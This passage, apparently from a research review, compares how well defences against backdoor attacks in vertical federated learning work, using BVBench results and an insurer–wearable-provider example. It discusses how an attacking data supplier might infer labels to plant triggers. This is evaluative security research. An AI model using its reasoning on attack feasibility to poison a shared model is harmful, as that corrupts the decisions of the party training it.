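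KUHAR, like Vehicle, has only two parties, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how VFLIP's vote worked there.

#### Universal Backdoor Defense

UBD left most of the attacks working. On every dataset except KUHAR, accuracy with UBD was higher than the undefended model's or at most about two points lower. But UBD lowered the ASR by more than two points only on NUS-WIDE. On PTB-XL, the ASR was 49.5% without UBD and 50.0% with it.

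In their own tests, Chen and colleagues reduced VILLAIN's success rate from almost 100% to between zero and 6%. However, they tested only two attacks, and several of the nine in BVBench replace the embedding or change the attacker's raw data, which makes a trigger harder to reconstruct by subtracting averages. The top model may also matter, because UBD's repair depends heavily on a batch-normalisation term that does nothing if the top model has no batch-normalisation layers. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether theirs has them.

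#### VFLMonitor and GBD

VFLMonitor reduced the average ASR on Vehicle from 73.7% to 29.0%, but mostly by replacing one wrong prediction with another. Utility recovery was 31.8%, slightly lower than the 35.7% without any defence.

GBD kept the model more useful. On Vehicle, it reduced the ASR to 37.6%, close to the 33.3% expected if the model ignored the trigger, and accuracy fell by less than three points. On all five datasets, however, utility recovery was slightly lower than without a defence. This is less surprising for GBD, because it is designed to detect triggered samples, and detecting them does not reveal their correct labels.

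Zhao and colleagues write that the defences which claim to restore correct predictions "all fail miserably", but NUS-WIDE is an exception. VFLMonitor's utility recovery on that dataset was 73.2%, against a clean accuracy of 76.7%. Gradient noise and embedding normalisation had utility recovery within nine percentage points of their own clean accuracy. None of the three did as well on the other datasets, and on PTB-XL, gradient noise reduced clean accuracy from 41.9% to 14.2%.

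#### Noise, pruning, normalisation and dropout

Gradient pruning had little effect on clean accuracy or on the attacks. Embedding dropout raised clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, perhaps because it prevents overfitting, but cut accuracy on KUHAR by more than half. It hardly affected the attacks.

Embedding normalisation had the best utility recovery on KUHAR but did not change the ASR on Vehicle. In the four-number example, the strong trigger produced an embedding of (2.4, 1.3, −1.1, −0.4), with a length of 2.97. Dividing by the length gives (0.81, 0.44, −0.37, −0.13), while the honest embedding becomes (0.60, −0.13, 0.27, 0.74). The attacker can no longer gain influence by sending larger numbers, but the top model can still recognise the pattern.

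Other tests help explain why results for gradient noise vary so much. Cho and colleagues tried DP-SGD, which limits the size of gradients and adds noise to them, against two versions of VILLAIN, one in which the attacker had to infer labels and one in which the attacker already knew them.

| Dataset | ASR without and with noise, labels inferred | ASR without and with noise, labels known |
|---|---|---|
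| CIFAR-10 | 87.0% and 20.4% | 99.8% and 64.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 75.7% and 11.5% | 100.0% and 85.4% |
| ImageNette | 96.7% and 23.8% | 97.4% and 89.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | 89.3% and 23.7% | 100.0% and 96.8% |
| Bank | 46.0% and 52.6% | 100.0% and 55.9% |

On the first four datasets, noise worked much better against the attacker that needed the gradients to find its samples than against the attacker that knew the labels. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the attacker that knew the labels also poisoned more samples and started earlier. But it suggests that noise works partly by disrupting label inference. If so, noise offers less protection against a supplier that can identify target-class customers from its own records.

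Cho and colleagues also tried pruning the model's neurons instead of gradient values. This only reduced VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 79% when the attacker inferred the labels, and barely reduced it when the attacker knew them.

### Several targets and several attackers

When an attacker planted triggers for every class, most defences left the ASR close to its level in the single-target tests, and they protected the largest class least. An average across classes can hide this difference. On Satellite, for example, VFLIP reduced the ASR to below 10% for three of the four classes but raised it for the largest. A damaged model that predicted the largest class for almost every input would produce the same pattern.

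Defences did little against two attackers that shared a target class. When the attackers targeted different classes, a defence could help one of them. VFLIP, for example, sometimes suppressed one attacker's backdoor while the other's success rate rose. A defender that looked only at the average success rate over both attackers would miss this.

### What BVBench left out

BVBench covers the three families of defence unevenly. It includes VFLIP, VFLMonitor and GBD, which check embeddings at prediction time, but omits FILTER, which removes poisoned samples during training. It also includes UBD, which estimates a trigger from stored embeddings, but no method that searches for a trigger as Neural Cleanse does. The benchmark omits the confusional autoencoder, so it doesn't test disguised labels.

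BVBench leaves out the gradient replacement and triggerless attacks. An earlier benchmark, *VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), includes some backdoor tests but no realistic datasets, according to Zhao and colleagues. Some of the researchers behind *VFLAIR* also developed the confusional autoencoder.

### How much could a supplier really know?

Zhao and colleagues' view that no existing attack is feasible in practice depends on the insurer keeping its task secret. The insurer doesn't even have to tell the wearable provider how many classes there are.

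Other researchers consider it realistic for an attacker to know a few labels. Liu and colleagues, who designed the triggerless attack, point out that labelled examples may be public or for sale, and that the parties cooperate on a training objective and typically share a few examples before they start. Hu and colleagues write that an attacker can learn the labels of a few samples "by offline methods".

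Researchers also disagree about what one attack, LFBA, requires. *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as needing neither task labels nor target-class samples, because gradients reveal which samples belong together. Zhao and colleagues list it among the attacks that require knowledge of the target class. Both could be partly right, because a provider might be able to use gradients to group customers who share a label without learning which group is "low risk".

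The insurance example suggests that complete ignorance is too strong an assumption. A provider that supplies activity data to an insurer can guess that the model concerns risk, and its own insured employees may know their risk class. Those few labels could be enough for VILLAIN, which needs only one known sample from the target class. The more realistic attack that Zhao and colleagues propose, in which the attacker tests triggers after deployment to see what each one does, also requires the attacker to see some of the insurer's decisions. From those, it may be able to learn some labels before the insurer next trains the model.

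BVBench's main results do not settle whether a supplier could obtain labels, because the benchmark gives each attack the knowledge that its inventors assumed. Attackers had this help even where success rates were low on KUHAR, so those rates are better evidence that a few labels are often not enough for a successful attack than that a supplier could never obtain them.

Zhao and colleagues are equally strict with defences that need clean reference embeddings. Chen and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that an active party needs validation data anyway to check its model. That is true of the labels, which belong to the insurer, but the embeddings in the validation set still come from the suppliers, and the insurer cannot be sure that the wearable provider sent honest ones.
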